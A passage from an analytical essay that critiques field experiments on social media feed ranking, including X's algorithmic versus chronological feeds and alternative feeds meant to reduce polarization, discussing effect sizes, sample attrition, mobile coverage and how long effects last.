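The paper's headline figures, presented as averages over all five feeds, show that time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. These figures probably cover only the two constructive feeds, which started a month before the others, because they match the separate figures for those two to within about a thousandth of a minute. A simple average of the five results for X gives a gain of 0.13 minutes. The paper's claim that better feeds need not conflict with a platform's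 business may still be right, but whether it holds depends a great deal on the feed and the platform.

### Turning X's own ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's existing feeds by switching some users between the chronological and algorithmic versions. The 4,965 people who completed the experiment answered questions about their political views.

People who had been using the chronological feed became more conservative after switching to the algorithmic one. Their overall views on policy and current events shifted by 0.12 SD compared with those who stayed where they were. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching in the other direction had no measurable effect on these views, and neither switch affected affective polarization. X's ranking therefore moved opinions without moving feelings,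 while the feeds that Stray and colleagues tested moved feelings slightly. (They didn't report effects on policy opinions.)

X's algorithm showed Democrats more conservative posts, but their views hardly changed, which is a little evidence about the effect of showing people opposing views. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. The experiment was too small to compare the groups reliably, but Democrats showed no sign of reacting against the extra conservative posts.

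Switching the algorithmic feed on had different effects from switching it off, and this matters for every test in this section. People who began following conservative activists on the algorithmic feed would still have had those accounts in their feeds after going back to the chronological one. Most participants in a test of a new feed have used the old one for years, and the accounts they follow partly reflect what it showed them. A new ranking might have a larger effect on someone who has just joined. The two switches may also have had different effects because the people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

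### Which feeds offered another view

Only some of these tests are relevant to the argument about counterpoints. The hostile-post experiment, the Bluesky experiment and the two constructive feeds changed the tone of what people saw, or who wrote it, but did not aim to show them opposing views. They support the proposal to add civility to a recommender, but they can't show whether civil opposing views do any good.

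The Facebook and YouTube-style experiments showed people more content from the other side and found no clear effect on attitudes, good or bad. Of the five feeds that Stray and colleagues tested, the one with added news comes closest to offering a balanced mix of views. Its effect is similar to the 0.03 SD that Levy found when he offered Facebook users news outlets from the other side. But half of the added posts came from moderate outlets. The software also chose posts that resembled what each user already saw, without checking that the selection was still balanced, so some users may have received mostly news from their own side.

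The effect of the outlets' politics also cannot be separated from the effect of having more news of any kind. Every added post pushed others further down, and some of the displaced posts were probably angrier. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group news from the other side, another news from their own side, and a third an equal number of posts on a nonpolitical topic such as gardening.

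The stereotype-challenging feed showed people surprising political posts, but many didn't argue against the user's position. For example, a report that Texas produces more solar power than California would surprise some people on both sides. The feed also included some posts in which a source the user usually agreed with said something the user would reject, which is how surprising validators are supposed to work. However, the software put the general stereotype-breaking posts ahead of these in the queue, so the weak result is little evidence against validators.

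This feed also partly addresses the worry about fringe material. It filtered out strongly partisan posts, outrage bait, conspiracy theories and excessive gloom, and alternated between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning posts. It showed that software can supply filtered but unexpected political posts on three platforms for months. But the filters relied on a language model to classify posts as conspiratorial, with thresholds that the team set by reading sample posts.

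The cross-party feed is the closest thing to bridging-based ranking in an ordinary feed, but it used a language model to predict what Democrats and Republicans would think of its posts instead of asking them. The researchers didn't systematically check these predictions against real people's views. The feed's weak results might mean that showing people posts both parties approve of doesn't reduce hostility, or that the model predicted approval poorly. No experiment has yet tested the design suggested earlier, in which a recommender reserves a place for the opposing post that people on the user's own side rate most highly.

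### Phones, creators and people who leave

Browser extensions can change what people see on a computer but not in a phone app, where most people use social media. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so some participants could have seen the usual feed up to 70% of the time. If someone saw 40% of their posts on a computer and the effect grew in proportion to exposure, an effect of 0.027 SD would become about 0.07 SD once the platform changed the feed on both computers and phones. But in the chatbot experiment described earlier, people who got more of the hidden arguments were no more persuaded, so the effect may not grow with exposure.

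These tests also change the feeds of only a few thousand people. If Facebook rewarded constructive posts for everybody, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more of them, and users who had become less hostile might share less hostile material. Stray and colleagues expect these effects to make the benefits larger. But the benefits might also shrink, because people who write for a living would soon learn what the software counts as constructive. A politician could open an attack with a touching personal story, for example, and a test on a small group of users would not reveal this problem.

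More than 255,000 people started the screening survey for the five-feed experiment, but only about 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 completed the final survey. People left the control group and the five feeds at similar rates, so the comparisons between them are probably fair. But those who stayed had let researchers record their feeds for months in return for a few dollars, so they may be more trusting than most people or care less about what is in their feeds. Also, 62% of the sample leaned Democratic.

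How long the effects last is the hardest question to answer. Stray and colleagues argue that fading matters less for a feed than for a single conversation or article, because a platform can leave the new ranking on indefinitely. Their argument holds if the effect lasts as long as the ranking stays on. In the Turkish experiment, an early drop in hostility had disappeared by seven months. People took the final survey for the five feeds only three to four months after they started using them.
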